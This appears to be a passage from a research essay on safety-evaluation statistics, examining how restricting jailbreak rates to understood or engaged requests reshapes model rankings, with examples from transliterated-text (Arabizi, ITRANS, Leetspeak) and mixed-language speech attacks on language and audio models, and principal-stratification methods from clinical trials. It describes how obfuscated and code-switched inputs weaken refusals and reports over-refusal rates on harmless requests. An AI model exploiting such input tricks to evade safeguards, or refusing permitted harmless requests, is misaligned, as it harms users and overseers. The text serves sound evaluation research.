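Bin Safi's results show how much a ranking can change when only engaged responses are counted. Of the ten models, Gemma-3-27B gave on-topic answers to the largest share of all the Arabizi requests, but at least four models have higher rates among engaged responses. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests overall but has the highest of these rates, at about 45% compared with Gemma-3-27B's 15.8%.

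Rankings by refusal rate can also reverse. Gemma-3-27B refused about 74% of the Arabizi requests and Gemma-2-2B refused 3.5%, but among engaged responses the rates were 84% and 100%. Gemma-2-2B's 100% is based on only seven responses, and its 95% interval runs from 59% to 100%. *SkillSafetyBench* reports a similarly small sample for an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools. The agent's attack success rate in one domain reaches 100% when only completed tasks are counted, but it completed just three.

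### A bias test where training changed the denominator

The most detailed evidence on shifting denominators comes from a test of social bias. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B in stages and tested the resulting versions on KoBBQ, a Korean set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. The main analysis used 8,139 ambiguous items, whose passages do not contain enough information to answer the question, so the correct choice is "unknown". A model that names someone anyway gives either the stereotyped answer or the counter-stereotyped one.

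The first stage of training taught the model to write short, plain responses in Korean and had nothing to do with bias. The next stage was safety training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The table gives the results as percentages, and its first row is 100 minus the published rate of "unknown" choices.

| | Original model | After style training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
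| Answered instead of choosing "unknown" | 18.59 | 19.90 | 7.20 |
| Stereotyped answers, out of all items | 16.02 | 17.16 | 6.70 |
| Stereotyped answers, out of answered items | 86.19 | 86.23 | 93.04 |

Safety training cut stereotyped answers by more than half, yet the model looks more biased in the last row. In Han's item-by-item count, the model gave 1,397 stereotyped answers and 223 counter-stereotyped ones before safety training. Afterwards, it chose "unknown" for 827 (59%) of the first group and 168 (75%) of the second. Because a larger share of the counter-stereotyped answers changed to "unknown", the stereotyped share of the remaining answers rose. Only 11 new stereotyped answers appeared on items where the model had previously chosen "unknown".

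Han's counts also allow a comparison on identical items, which the paper does not make. On the 564 items that both versions answered, the model gave 527 stereotyped answers before safety training (93.4%) and 524 after it (92.9%). The rise from 86% to 93% therefore came from the items that dropped out.

To separate the two influences, Han writes the share of all items with a stereotyped answer as *S* = *A* × *L*, where *A* is the share of items the model answers and *L* is the stereotyped share of those answers. With 0 for the earlier version and 1 for the later one, the change is

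*S*₁ − *S*₀ = *L*₀ × (*A*₁ − *A*₀) + *A*₁ × (*L*₁ − *L*₀).

The first term measures the effect of answering more or less often, and the second measures the change in the composition of the answers. For the safety stage, the figures in the table give about −11.0 points for the first term and +0.5 for the second. Han computed the same split for 17 comparisons between a trained version and the original. The first term ranged from −13.42 to +1.47 points, and the second from 0.00 to +0.45.

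Han declines to conclude that training left the model's underlying preference for stereotypes alone and changed only its readiness to answer. *L*₀ and *L*₁ describe different items, and training helped determine which ones. Of the items that the model answered before or after safety training, it answered only 34.6% both times. The formula does not support that conclusion either, because it is an algebraic identity that would hold for any two models, whatever their preferences. A small second term is also to be expected from a model that seldom answers, since *A*₁ multiplies any change in composition.

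A harmful-compliance rate computed only over requests the model understood has the same structure, with understanding in place of answering and harmful compliance in place of stereotyped answers. However, misreading more requests does not mean a model's safety training has improved, whereas answering ambiguous questions less often is an improvement in KoBBQ because "unknown" is the right response to them.

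Han's results also show that a denominator can change unintentionally. The answer rate rose by 0.5 to 1.3 points in three runs of the style training, but fell by 1.4 to 1.6 points in three control runs with the same questions and unedited responses. Test format can have a similar effect. Han cites an experiment by Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) in which changing the answer format reversed the ranking of models on bias, because the models refused more in free text.

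### Nine audio models and mixed-language speech

For harmful requests, the speech tests by Ceccatelli and colleagues give enough detail to compare rankings under both denominators. The researchers translated 100 harmful English requests into German, Spanish, French and Italian. GPT-4o then combined the translations into sentences that switch between two languages, and a synthetic voice read everything aloud. A native or near-native speaker of all five languages checked the text and the recordings.

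Each of the nine models received the requests as audio in five single languages, four mixtures of English with another language, and six mixtures without English. GPT-4.1 labelled each response a refusal, a deflection or a jailbreak. The deflection label comes from *TukaBench* (2026), a study of harmful requests in African languages. *TukaBench* recommends reporting deflections and jailbreaks together because either rate alone can mislead. Ceccatelli and colleagues also ran 100 matching harmless requests in each language and mixture. The table shows the averages over the nine models, in percent.

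| | One language | English mixed with another language | Two languages other than English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: refused | 81.5 | 79.3 | 69.8 |
| Harmful requests: deflected | 2.0 | 3.7 | 9.3 |
| Harmful requests: jailbroken | 16.4 | 17.0 | 20.9 |
| Harmless requests: refused | 24.6 | 24.8 | 27.3 |
| Harmless requests: deflected | 4.6 | 7.4 | 16.7 |
| Harmless requests: carried out | 70.9 | 67.6 | 55.7 |

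The harmless requests show that speech mixing languages is harder for the models to understand, especially when the mixture doesn't include English. The effect varies greatly between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro deflected 1.5% of harmful requests in non-English mixtures, while Audio Flamingo 3 deflected 27.3%. A score limited to engaged responses (refusals and jailbreaks) would therefore cover nearly all of Gemini's requests but less than three quarters of Flamingo's.

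The next table shows recalculated results for three models on the non-English mixtures. The counts come from the published percentages of 600 requests per model. The last row is not in the paper.

| | Gemma 4 | Flamingo | SALMoNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 348 | 268 | 506 |
| Deflected | 54 | 164 | 30 |
| Jailbroken | 198 | 167 | 64 |
| Jailbroken, out of all requests | 33.0% | 27.8% | 10.7% |
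| Jailbroken, out of engaged responses | 36.3% | 38.4% | 11.2% |

Gemma 4 looks less safe than Flamingo over all requests, but the ranking reverses when only engaged responses are counted. Flamingo gave fewer harmful answers but also refused fewer requests, so it looks less safe once its 164 deflections are excluded.

Neither ranking is well supported. The overall difference is 5.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 10. Among engaged responses, the difference is 2.1 points in the other direction, with an interval from about −4 to +8. These intervals are rough because they treat all 600 requests as independent, when they are 100 requests in six versions each, and both models received the same ones. The choice of denominator can decide which model looks safer, but these results don't establish which is more willing to comply, because that depends partly on what Flamingo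 would have done with the requests it deflected.

Labelling errors could also restore the original order. Two people checked a sample of the judge's labels from the whole study, and in 23 of 120 comparisons (19%) the judge called a response a jailbreak while the person called it a deflection. If 15 of Flamingo's 167 jailbreaks were really deflections and all of Gemma 4's labels were right, Gemma 4 would again look slightly worse among engaged responses.

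The remaining models mostly keep their places. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Omni also swap places, but they are less than 1.2 points apart by either score. Voxtral is the least safe of the nine models and Gemini the safest by both scores.

The denominator has a larger effect when the comparison is between input formats. Flamingo's jailbreak rate over all requests is 23.6% for speech in one language and 27.8% for the non-English mixtures, a rise of 4.2 points. Among engaged responses, it rises from 26.2% to 38.4%, or 12.2 points, so the measured effect of mixed speech is almost three times as large. Flamingo tended to describe recordings instead of answering them, so Ceccatelli and colleagues had it, unlike the other models, transcribe each recording first and then respond to its own transcript. Some of its deflections may therefore reflect transcription errors.

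### When refusals pass for understanding

SALMoNN engaged with 95% of the harmful requests in the non-English mixtures, more than Flamingo or Gemma 4. If engagement measured comprehension, SALMoNN would be among the better models at understanding requests, and excluding its few deflections would barely change its score. It would look like the second safest of the nine models whether the score covered all requests or only those it engaged with.

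Other tests suggest that SALMoNN understood little of what it heard. It failed almost completely at transcription and solved only 2.2% of spoken maths problems. It also refused 69.2% of the harmless requests in the same mixtures, deflected 17.8% and carried out 12.7%. Most of its apparent engagement with harmful requests may therefore come from refusing whatever it hears. Some of those refusals may also be empty responses.

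SALMoNN does extract some information from speech, since it identified the topic of a recording 54.1% of the time with seven topics to choose from and refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones. But its results are hard to reconcile with understanding 95% of the requests. Its jailbreak rate fell by more than half, from 24.8% in single languages to 10.7% in the non-English mixtures, and so did the share of harmless requests it carried out, from 27.6% to 12.7%. A model that had become better at detecting harm would refuse more harmful requests and keep helping with harmless ones.

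A rule based on engagement thus corrects Flamingo's score for misunderstanding and leaves SALMoNN's almost untouched.

### Would lost comprehension alone reduce jailbreaks?

Ceccatelli and colleagues make an argument that doesn't depend on the choice of denominator. A model deflects requests it can't understand, so if mixing languages in speech only made requests harder to understand, jailbreaks should become rarer. Instead, the average jailbreak rate rose from 16.39% in single languages to 20.92% in non-English mixtures. They conclude that misunderstanding cannot explain the jailbreaks and that the models' safety training is failing.

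The logic is sound if a model either understands a request or misses it completely, never gives harmful help when it misses it, and never finds a request easier to understand when languages are mixed. If the model's willingness to comply with each understood request also stayed the same, mixed speech could only remove harmful answers. Harmful answers instead rose in eight of the nine models, all except SALMoNN, so these conditions can't all be true, and the rise does not depend on one unusual system.

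The size of the rise is less certain because the two averages cover different languages. The single-language average includes English, which usually had the lowest jailbreak rate, but these mixtures contain no English, so some of the rise may come from leaving it out. Even if no English request had succeeded, the other four languages would average 20.5% (16.39 × 5 / 4), slightly below the mixtures' 20.92%. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, leaving out English could explain nearly all of the rise, but not all of it.

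Judge errors could also explain the published 4.5-point rise, because the judge agreed least with people on non-English mixtures (76.7%, compared with 87.8% on single languages). Most disagreements were over whether a response was a deflection or a jailbreak, and mixed speech produced many more deflections to mislabel. Correcting both averages with the error rates from the whole sample still leaves a rise of about 4.4 points. But this rough correction assumes that the judge makes each kind of error equally often in both conditions, and its lower agreement on mixtures gives some reason to doubt that.

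The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that models either understand a request or miss it entirely. One harmful request in the set asks for ransomware that encrypts files on many computers and demands payment, and its harmless counterpart asks for a program that encrypts a user's files. A model that catches the encryption but misses the demand for payment could treat the first request as the second and write the program. Because the judge is instructed to count any on-topic response with some value towards the harmful goal as a jailbreak, the model would then produce a jailbreak because it understood too little. If mixed speech often has this effect, lost comprehension could raise the jailbreak rate without any change in how the model treats requests it recognises as harmful.

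The separate comprehension tests do not settle this. Voxtral solved 72.9% of the spoken maths problems yet had the highest jailbreak rate of the nine, which is good evidence that a model can understand speech fairly well and still have weak safeguards. But all these tests used one language at a time, and Voxtral's jailbreak rate was already 46.8% in that condition. Its high rate is mostly due to the model itself and does little to explain why mixing languages added another three points.

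The results on harmless requests bear more directly on the effect of mixing languages. Voxtral carried out 96.0% of them in single languages but only 68.5% in non-English mixtures, while its harmful answers became slightly more frequent. Something must have offset the loss of comprehension. Either Voxtral refused less often when it fully understood a request, or it failed to detect the harm in requests it half understood. The rise in the jailbreak rate is the net result of these opposing effects, so it may understate how much mixed speech weakened refusal.

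## Can the requests understood under both conditions be found and compared?

A fair comparison of two models or input formats needs the same requests on both sides. An evaluator who wants to leave out misread requests can keep only those that would be understood under both conditions. Medical statisticians have studied the equivalent problem since the 1980s, because some patients die before a trial's outcome can be measured. They can learn little from a trial about which patients would have survived whichever treatment they received. Evaluators can learn more, because they can test the same request under both conditions.

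### Patients who die before the measurement

In *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, Rubin (2006) describes meeting this problem as a consultant on a drug trial for ALS, a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The trial measured lung capacity after two years, but many patients died before then. Comparing only the survivors in the two groups can mislead, because the drug may affect who survives. If it keeps very ill patients alive, their poor lung capacity lowers the treated group's average.

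Zhang and Rubin (2003), in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification When Some Outcomes are Truncated*, call such outcomes "truncated by death" rather than missing, because a dead patient has no quality of life to record.

James Robins proposed a solution in 1986, according to *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (Wang, Zhou and Richardson, 2016), which was to study only the patients who would survive whichever treatment they received. *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002) turned this into a general method. It grouped patients by what would happen to them under each treatment, and these groups became known as principal strata. A treatment can change whether a patient survives but not which stratum the patient belongs to, so researchers can treat the stratum like age or any other characteristic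 the patient had before the trial.

Rubin illustrates the strata with an invented drug. Higher scores mean a better quality of life. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the equivalent groups of requests for two conditions, a and b.

| Patients | Share | Score with the drug | Score without it | Equivalent requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 20% | 900 | 700 | Always understood |
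| Survive only with the drug | 40% | 600 | Dead | Understood only under a |
| Survive only without the drug | 20% | Dead | 800 | Understood only under b |
| Die either way | 20% | Dead | Dead | Never understood |

The drug raises the survival rate from 40% to 60%. It also raises the average score of the patients who would survive under either treatment by 200 points. Statisticians call this 200-point increase the survivor average causal effect. The drug's effect on the score is defined only for patients who would survive either way, because only they would have a score under both treatments.

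Comparing the observed survivors gives a different answer. With the drug, a third of the survivors are patients who would have survived without it and two thirds are patients it saved, so their average score is 700. Without the drug, half the survivors would have survived either way and half would have died if treated, so the average is 750. The drug seems to lower quality of life by 50 points, even though it raises the score by 200 for everyone who would survive either way.

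A comparison among survivors need not be a causal effect in any fixed population (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2026, *Identification multiplicity across study designs*). It can show a difference even when the treatment has no effect on anyone who would survive either way (Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki, 2026, *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework*). Likewise, Models A and B in the earlier example scored 30% and 17.3%, although they were equally willing to comply with any request they both understood.

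For requests, the equivalent of the survivor effect is

E[H(a) − H(b) | C(a) = 1 and C(b) = 1],

the difference in harmful compliance between the two conditions, averaged over the always-understood requests.

### What is undefined after a misunderstanding?

Rubin does not give dead patients a score, because any number would imply a judgement about how death compares with a poor quality of life. A frail 90-year-old might prefer living with a score of 600 to dying, while an Olympic athlete might not. Scoring deaths as zero can also hide a benefit. If the four strata in the example were equal in size, the drug would leave the death rate unchanged and help everyone who would survive with or without it, but the average effect would be (200 + 600 − 800 + 0) / 4 = 0.

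Harmful compliance can be scored even when the model misunderstands a request. If a model mishears a request for a poison and replies with a soup recipe, the user gets no harmful content, so H = 0. The overall rates under the two conditions therefore cover the same requests, and the difference between them measures a real effect of the condition on harm. Zehavi and Nevo (2021), in *A matching framework for truncation by death problems*, object that scoring deaths as zero mixes a treatment's effect on survival with its effect on the outcome. The overall rate similarly mixes comprehension with willingness to comply, which is a drawback when studying willingness but not when counting harmful answers.

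When a model misunderstands a request, its willingness to comply with the actual request is undefined, because it was responding to a different one. Rubin mentions a similar case in economics, the effect of job training on "wages (not income)". A person without a job can have an income of zero but has no wage. Willingness to comply is undefined in the same way as a wage, whereas actual harm, like income, still has a value after a misunderstanding.

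The analogy with death has limits because an evaluator can often make a misread request readable, for instance by typing out a recording. It therefore makes sense to ask what the model would do if it understood, though the answer may depend on how the evaluator helps it understand. Restricting the comparison to always-understood requests avoids this question, because the model already understands them under both conditions. Unlike death, comprehension also has degrees, so changing the cut-off for understanding can move a request from one stratum to another.

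### What a trial has to assume

Each patient in a trial receives only one of the treatments, so nobody can observe the patient's stratum. Ding and Li (2017), in *Causal Inference*, point out that the data also don't show how a patient's two potential outcomes are related. But a patient's result can rule out some strata. *Handling rescue therapy in myasthenia gravis clinical trials* gives the example of a patient in the control group who never needs rescue therapy, an extra treatment for worsening symptoms. That patient can't belong to the stratum of patients who would need it whichever treatment they received, but might have needed it on the new drug.

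Researchers often assume monotonicity, meaning that the treatment never causes a death. Everyone who survives without the treatment would then also survive with it, so the survival rate in the untreated group gives the share of patients who would survive either way. Wang and colleagues find a version of this assumption plausible for smoking and memory loss, because smoking is bad for overall health. They consider it more doubtful in trials for acute diseases, because running such a trial would typically be unethical if researchers already believed one treatment was better for survival.

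If monotonicity holds, the survival rate must be at least as high with the treatment as without it, as Imai (2008) notes in *Sharp bounds on the causal effects in randomized experiments with "truncation-by-death"*. Researchers can check this, but passing the check is only weak evidence for monotonicity. Rubin's invented drug passes, since 60% of patients survive with it and 40% without it, yet it violates monotonicity because a fifth of the patients survive only without it. A researcher who assumed monotonicity would conclude that the drug's effect on those who survive either way lies between −150 and 0, when it is actually +200.

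Even when monotonicity holds, the treated survivors include patients whom the treatment saved. Principal ignorability, in the version that Zehavi and Nevo use, is the assumption that treated survivors with the same recorded characteristics have the same outcomes on average, whether or not they would have survived without treatment. No trial can test this assumption, because it links a patient's outcome under one treatment to the same patient's survival under the other.

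For requests, principal ignorability would mean that a model complies with typed requests equally often whether it would understand or mishear them in speech. If the same held for spoken requests, and neither condition required adjusting for topic or any other characteristic, the difference between the typed and spoken compliance rates, each measured only on requests understood in that form, would equal the difference on requests understood in both. An evaluator who treats the first difference as the second is making this assumption, perhaps without realising it. The assumption fails whenever the requests a model mishears are unusually easy or hard to refuse.

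As a remedy, Rubin prefers to measure characteristics that predict both survival and the outcome. In his example, patients in the four strata have clearly different quality-of-life scores at the start of the trial, and those scores are enough to recover the whole table. In real data, characteristics rarely separate the strata this clearly.

### How much do Flamingo's published rates reveal?

Ceccatelli and colleagues published rates for each type of speech, but not the number of requests that a model engaged with in both. As with trial data, a reader can therefore only calculate bounds, the lowest and highest differences that fit the published rates. The calculations below apply Imai's method to the audio model Flamingo and are not in either paper. They count a request as understood if the model engaged with it.

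| Out of 100 requests | Speech in one language | Speech mixing two languages other than English |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 90.0 | 72.5 |
| Jailbroken | 23.6 | 27.8 |
| Jailbroken, as a share of engaged | 26.2% | 38.4% |

The difference among engaged responses is about 12 points. To find the difference on requests that Flamingo would engage with both times, suppose first that monotonicity holds, so that it would engage in single-language speech with every request it engages with in mixed speech. The calculation then has four steps:

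1. All 72.5 requests engaged in mixed speech are always-engaged. Their jailbreak rate in mixed speech is 27.8 / 72.5, or 38.4%.
2. In single-language speech, Flamingo also engages with another 17.5 requests (90.0 − 72.5). The published rates do not show how the 23.6 jailbreaks divide between these and the always-engaged requests.
3. If all 17.5 were jailbreaks, only 6.1 jailbreaks would be left for the always-engaged requests, a rate of 8.4%. If none were, all 23.6 would be among the always-engaged requests, a rate of 32.6%.
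4. The difference on always-engaged requests is therefore between 5.8 points (38.4 − 32.6) and 30.0 points (38.4 − 8.4).

Without monotonicity, the size of the always-engaged group is also unknown. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects on the always-survivor* (Chen, Cui and Yang, 2024) gives the general formula for its limits. The group is at most the smaller of the two engagement rates, here 72.5%, and at least their sum minus 100%, here 62.5%. The bounds are widest when the group is smallest. Flamingo would then engage with 27.5% of requests only in single-language speech and 10% only in mixed speech.

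The difference is lowest if all 10.0 of the requests the model engaged with only in mixed speech are jailbreaks and all 23.6 single-language jailbreaks are among the always-engaged requests. The jailbreak rates are then 17.8 / 62.5, or 28.5%, for mixed speech and 23.6 / 62.5, or 37.8%, for single-language speech, a difference of about −9 points. The difference is highest if the always-engaged requests include all 27.8 mixed-speech jailbreaks and none of the single-language ones. The rates are then 44.5% and 0%, a difference of about 45 points.

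Wang and colleagues describe a weaker assumption, that surviving under one treatment does not make a patient less likely to survive under the other. For Flamingo, the assumption is that engaging with a request in one type of speech does not make the model less likely to engage with it in the other. The always-engaged group is then at least 90.0% × 72.5%, or about 65.3%, of all requests.

| Assumption | Smallest possible always-engaged group | Difference in jailbreak rate |
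|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | −9 to 45 points |
| Engagement in one type of speech does not make it less likely in the other | 65.3% | −5 to 43 points |
| Flamingo engages in single-language speech with everything it engages with in mixed speech | 72.5% | 6 to 30 points |

Only monotonicity rules out the possibility that mixed speech makes Flamingo safer on the requests it always engages with. Under monotonicity, the lower limit on the effect for these requests is the rise in the overall jailbreak rate, 4.2 points, divided by the size of the always-engaged group. This makes precise the argument by Ceccatelli and colleagues that lost comprehension alone cannot increase jailbreaks. But the argument can easily fail, because if Flamingo engaged with more than 4.2% of requests only in mixed speech, those requests could account for the whole rise.

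Monotonicity is doubtful here because the published rates are averages over five single languages, including English, and six mixtures that exclude English. The bounds therefore compare a request in a randomly chosen language with the same request in a randomly chosen mixture, and monotonicity would have to hold for all 30 pairings. Flamingo scored 84.9% for transcribing Spanish and 72.1% for French, so it could easily misread a request in French but engage with the Spanish–Italian version. Comparing each mixture with its own two languages would make the assumption more plausible.

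Sampling error gives the 4.2-point rise a 95% interval from about −1 to 9 points if all the responses are independent, so even under monotonicity the data do not firmly establish that the difference is positive. Engagement is also an imperfect test of understanding, because Flamingo refused 35.0% of harmless requests in a single language and may have refused some harmful ones without understanding them.

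Imai also considers assuming that patients who would survive under either treatment are healthier than those who would survive under only one. A similar assumption about requests would narrow the range of possible differences. Suppose monotonicity holds. If, in single-language speech, Flamingo complies less often with always-engaged requests than with those it fails to engage with in mixed speech, the true difference is between 12 and 30 points, so the comparison of engaged responses understates it. If Flamingo complies more often with always-engaged requests, the true difference is between 6 and 12 points. Doctors often have good reason to expect healthier patients to score better, but a request that is easy to understand isn't obviously easier or harder to refuse.

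Low comprehension usually makes the bounds less informative. Bin Safi's ten models engaged with 98.8% of requests in Arabic but only 30.4% in Arabizi (Arabic in Latin letters). Monotonicity is nearly guaranteed because the models engaged with almost everything in Arabic. The on-topic rate among engaged responses rises by almost 11 points from Arabic to Arabizi, but for requests the models engaged with in both scripts, the change could be anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 16. The published rates do not show how many of the on-topic Arabic answers were to those requests.

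### Running every request under both conditions

An evaluator who has the individual responses does not need most of these assumptions. The evaluator can submit each request under both conditions, record whether the model understood it each time, and count the requests in each stratum. These records identify the always-understood requests, so the evaluator can compare harmful answers between the two conditions on those requests alone.

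Comparing the models only on requests both understood corrects the ranking in the earlier example, where Model C scored 27.3% and Model A 30.0% although C was more willing to comply. Both models understood 550 of the requests, 450 easy and 100 hard. On these, A gives harmful answers to 45 easy requests and 50 hard ones, for a score of 17.3%, while C still scores 27.3%. The 10-point difference matches the difference in the models' willingness to comply with each kind of request.

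Some studies already have the data needed to find and compare the requests understood under both conditions. Ceccatelli and colleagues used the same 100 requests in every language and mixture, so cross-tabulating the responses would replace Flamingo's bounds with counts. Bin Safi's 200 requests appear in all six written forms. Zhou and colleagues made such a comparison by looking only at mixed-language prompts whose meaning the model had recovered in both versions, although they tested comprehension in a separate run.

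### Random responses and separate runs

Sorting requests into principal strata is harder when a model chooses its words partly at random. In *Imagine a Can Opener*, Dawid and Didelez (2012) argue that these strata are meaningful only in rare cases of strong functional dependence, roughly, when a patient's characteristics and treatment fully determine the result. A model that always picks the most likely next word fits this description, but one that understands a recording on six runs out of ten does not, because the recording doesn't belong to a single stratum.

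For such a model, an evaluator could define always-understood requests as those it understands on, say, at least 90% of runs under each condition. Finding them takes several runs per request. With only one run, a request that the model understands 60% of the time has a 60% chance of passing under that condition. If the evaluator runs it ten times and requires at least nine successes, the chance falls to about 5%, while a request that the model understands 95% of the time still has about a 91% chance of passing.

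Using the same responses to sort requests and to score them can create a false difference. Suppose a model understands 1,000 requests perfectly, both typed and spoken, and has a 20% chance of answering any of them harmfully on each run. The judge recognises that the model understood every typed request. For spoken requests, it recognises understanding in all 200 harmful answers but in only half of the 800 refusals, because the rest are too brief to show it. The evaluator therefore keeps 600 requests, and the rate of harmful answers among them is 33% when spoken (200 of 600) but still about 20% when typed.

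| Harmful answers to the 600 requests kept | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| In the responses used for sorting | 120 (20.0%) | 200 (33.3%) |
| In fresh responses | 120 (20.0%) | 120 (20.0%) |

Speech looks more dangerous in the first row because the filter removed half the spoken refusals. Both formats cover the same requests, so matching the requests is not enough to prevent this error. The difference disappears in fresh responses because the chance variation that let a request pass the filter does not carry over to the next run.

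Requests that are more likely to get a harmful answer may also be more likely to pass the filter. The harmful-answer rates for both formats could then be higher than for a more typical set of requests. Comparing the formats would still be fair for the requests kept, because the evaluator fixed the list before collecting the responses to be scored.

A way to combine repeated runs with this separation is to:

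1. Choose the comprehension test, the cut-off and the number of runs before looking at any safety results.
2. Run every request several times under each condition and keep those that pass under both.
3. Run the kept requests again under both conditions, and count every new response, including any in which the model misreads the request.

The evaluator has to count newly misread requests because dropping them would let the results affect the selection again. A strict cut-off should leave few of them. This procedure is a proposal based on the statistical ideas above, not an established protocol for safety tests.

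If a model always gives the same response, repeating the run adds no information, so the evaluator needs a comprehension test that does not use the scored response, such as asking the model to summarise the request. But a model can identify a meaning when asked and still fail to act on it in an ordinary conversation, as several models did with Arabizi. A correct summary can therefore place a request in the always-understood group even though the model misreads it in the scored response. Checking whether the model also engages with the request would catch some of these cases, but it risks counting refusals as understanding again.

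### Is the always-understood group worth studying?

Even if the requests understood under both conditions could be identified perfectly, there may be too few to be useful. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* warns that the role of such a group in decisions is unclear when it is small or does not exist. The models tested by Broomfield and colleagues understood only 2.83% of harmful requests in Welsh and Tamil images, so a list of 1,000 would contain at most about 28 requests understood under both conditions. If a model answered 6 out of 30 such requests harmfully, its rate of harmful answers would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 39%.

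Evaluators can count the requests understood under both conditions and publish that number next to the result. They can also write more requests until this group is large enough for a precise estimate. However, more requests will not make the group more typical of the full list. When the group is only a few percent of the list, the test may provide little evidence about the model's willingness to comply in that format.

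The group of requests understood under both conditions also changes with each pair of conditions, which can make a ranking of several models contradictory. In this invented example, each of three models misreads every request on one topic. The table shows how often each model gives a harmful answer to the requests it understands.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 10% | Misread | 30% |
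| Topic 2 | 30% | 10% | Misread |
| Topic 3 | Misread | 30% | 10% |

When each pair of models is compared on the requests both understand, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A, so no ranking fits all three results. Using only the requests that every model understands would give one common set for comparison, but in this example there are no such requests. In a large benchmark, the model with the poorest comprehension would largely determine which requests are in that set.

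Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when they follow patients over time, because the group that would survive to two years differs from the group that would survive to one. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (Barnatchez, Butler and colleagues, 2026) suggests reporting how each group differs from all enrolled patients. One of its measures is the standardised mean difference, which is the average of a characteristic among all patients minus its average among those who would survive under either treatment, divided by the standard deviation among all patients.

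An evaluator could do the same for requests. If requests average 18 words in the full list and 15 words in the always-understood group, with a standard deviation of 6 words, the standardised difference is (18 − 15) / 6 = 0.5. Requests in the always-understood group are then noticeably shorter on average, and the evaluator could check whether the group also lacks certain topics. Medical researchers have to assume monotonicity to estimate such differences, but an evaluator with paired runs can calculate them directly.

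A third objection is that nobody outside the test sends only the requests in this group. At the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen criticised the use of principal strata in an HIV vaccine trial to study the vaccine's effect on the amount of virus in people who would become infected with or without it. Tchetgen Tchetgen objected, "You have no idea who those individuals are." Nobody would know who they were in the next population either.

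Devan Mehrotra defended the trial's approach, explaining that the vaccine was less likely to prevent infection. *Commentary on "Principal stratification"* (Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson, 2011) also argues that some effects of vaccines after infection are of scientific interest. A vaccine that does not prevent infection might still make it milder, but comparing everyone who becomes infected could mislead if the vaccine affects who becomes infected.

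Evaluators can answer half of Tchetgen Tchetgen's objection because they can list the always-understood requests. The other half remains because attackers do not choose requests for being clear in two formats, and they can reword a request or switch to a format that works better. A result for the always-understood group can therefore show whether speech weakens a model's refusals when it understands what it hears, but not how much harmful help the model would give its users.

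Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, questions whether researchers choose principal strata because they care about them or because the method is available. Pearl accepts that when death truncates an outcome, the effect on patients who would survive either way can be the real question. But he argues that "frameworks should serve, not alter research questions", and that most studies using principal strata never explain why the stratum they report matters.

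One of Pearl's examples is the effect of a grandfather's income on a child's education. Some of that effect may pass through the father's education, and a researcher may want to know how much of the effect in all families does not. An analysis using principal strata can estimate this only for the few, unusual families in which the grandfather's income made no difference to the father's education.

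The same substitution can happen in a safety test. Speech can change what a model understands, and it may separately change how willing the model is to comply. An evaluator may want to measure the change in willingness across the whole list of requests. The always-understood group excludes every request that speech kept the model from understanding, so its result holds for the whole list only if the effect would have been the same on those requests.

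Pearl also notes that membership in a stratum can change outside the study, since people who follow a treatment plan in a trial may not do so in ordinary life. Similarly, if the next version of a model understands more speech, some requests that were understood only in text will join the always-understood group, and the old result will not show how the model treats them.

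## What is learned by making every request understandable, or by adjusting for comprehension?

The requests that a model understands under both conditions may be few and unlike the rest, so an evaluator who wants the full-comprehension rate for a whole list needs another approach. The evaluator can change the input so that the model can understand every request and then count its responses, or leave the input alone and use the understood requests to estimate how the model would have treated the ones it misread.

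### Letting the model decode each request first

Bin Safi changed the input for five of the ten models, using 50 harmful requests in each of the three rewritten forms (Arabizi, ITRANS and Leetspeak). Each model received every request in three versions: the rewritten text, as before; the model's own conversion of that text to its ordinary script; and the correct ordinary text. The third version shows how often the model would refuse if its conversion were perfect.

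The table averages the published results over the five models. The averages are not in the paper.

| | Arabizi | ITRANS | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused as rewritten | 21.6% | 33.2% | 51.2% |
| Refused after the model's own decoding | 24.4% | 67.2% | 58.8% |
| Refused in the ordinary script | 93.2% | 92.8% | 98.8% |
| Similarity of the decoding to the correct text (1 = identical) | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

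Decoding raised refusal in eleven of the fifteen combinations of model and script, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in three. The largest increase was for Gemma-3-4B on ITRANS, where refusal rose from 34% to 86%. The model refused 100% of the same requests in Devanagari, so decoding closed 79% of the gap between the two scripts.

Results for Arabizi barely improved. Arabizi has no standard spelling, so a model could misconvert one harmful word, making the request harmless, and then answer it. At most 2% of the responses to decoded Arabizi requests contained specific harmful content, so the low refusal rate mostly reflects bad decoding.

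Across the fifteen combinations, decoding closed more of the gap where the model's conversion was closer to the correct text (r = 0.62). This fits the idea that much of the drop in refusals happens because models fail to understand the requests, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if we treat the combinations as independent, the 95% interval for r runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. Much of the pattern also comes from differences between scripts. Models converted ITRANS well and improved a lot, while they converted Arabizi poorly and improved little. Within Arabizi there is almost no relationship, and within ITRANS the model that improved most had the least accurate conversions.

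Decoding can also destroy comprehension. Llama-3.2-3B refused 74% of the Leetspeak requests as written but only 42% after converting them, because its conversions were poor (a similarity of 0.54). It had engaged with 88% of the full set of Leetspeak requests, so it could evidently read most of them unconverted. An evaluator can avoid this by supplying the correct text, but that amounts to testing in the ordinary script.

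### What decoding removes besides the confusion

Decoding makes Arabizi requests easier to read, but it also removes any effect of the script on the model's willingness to comply.

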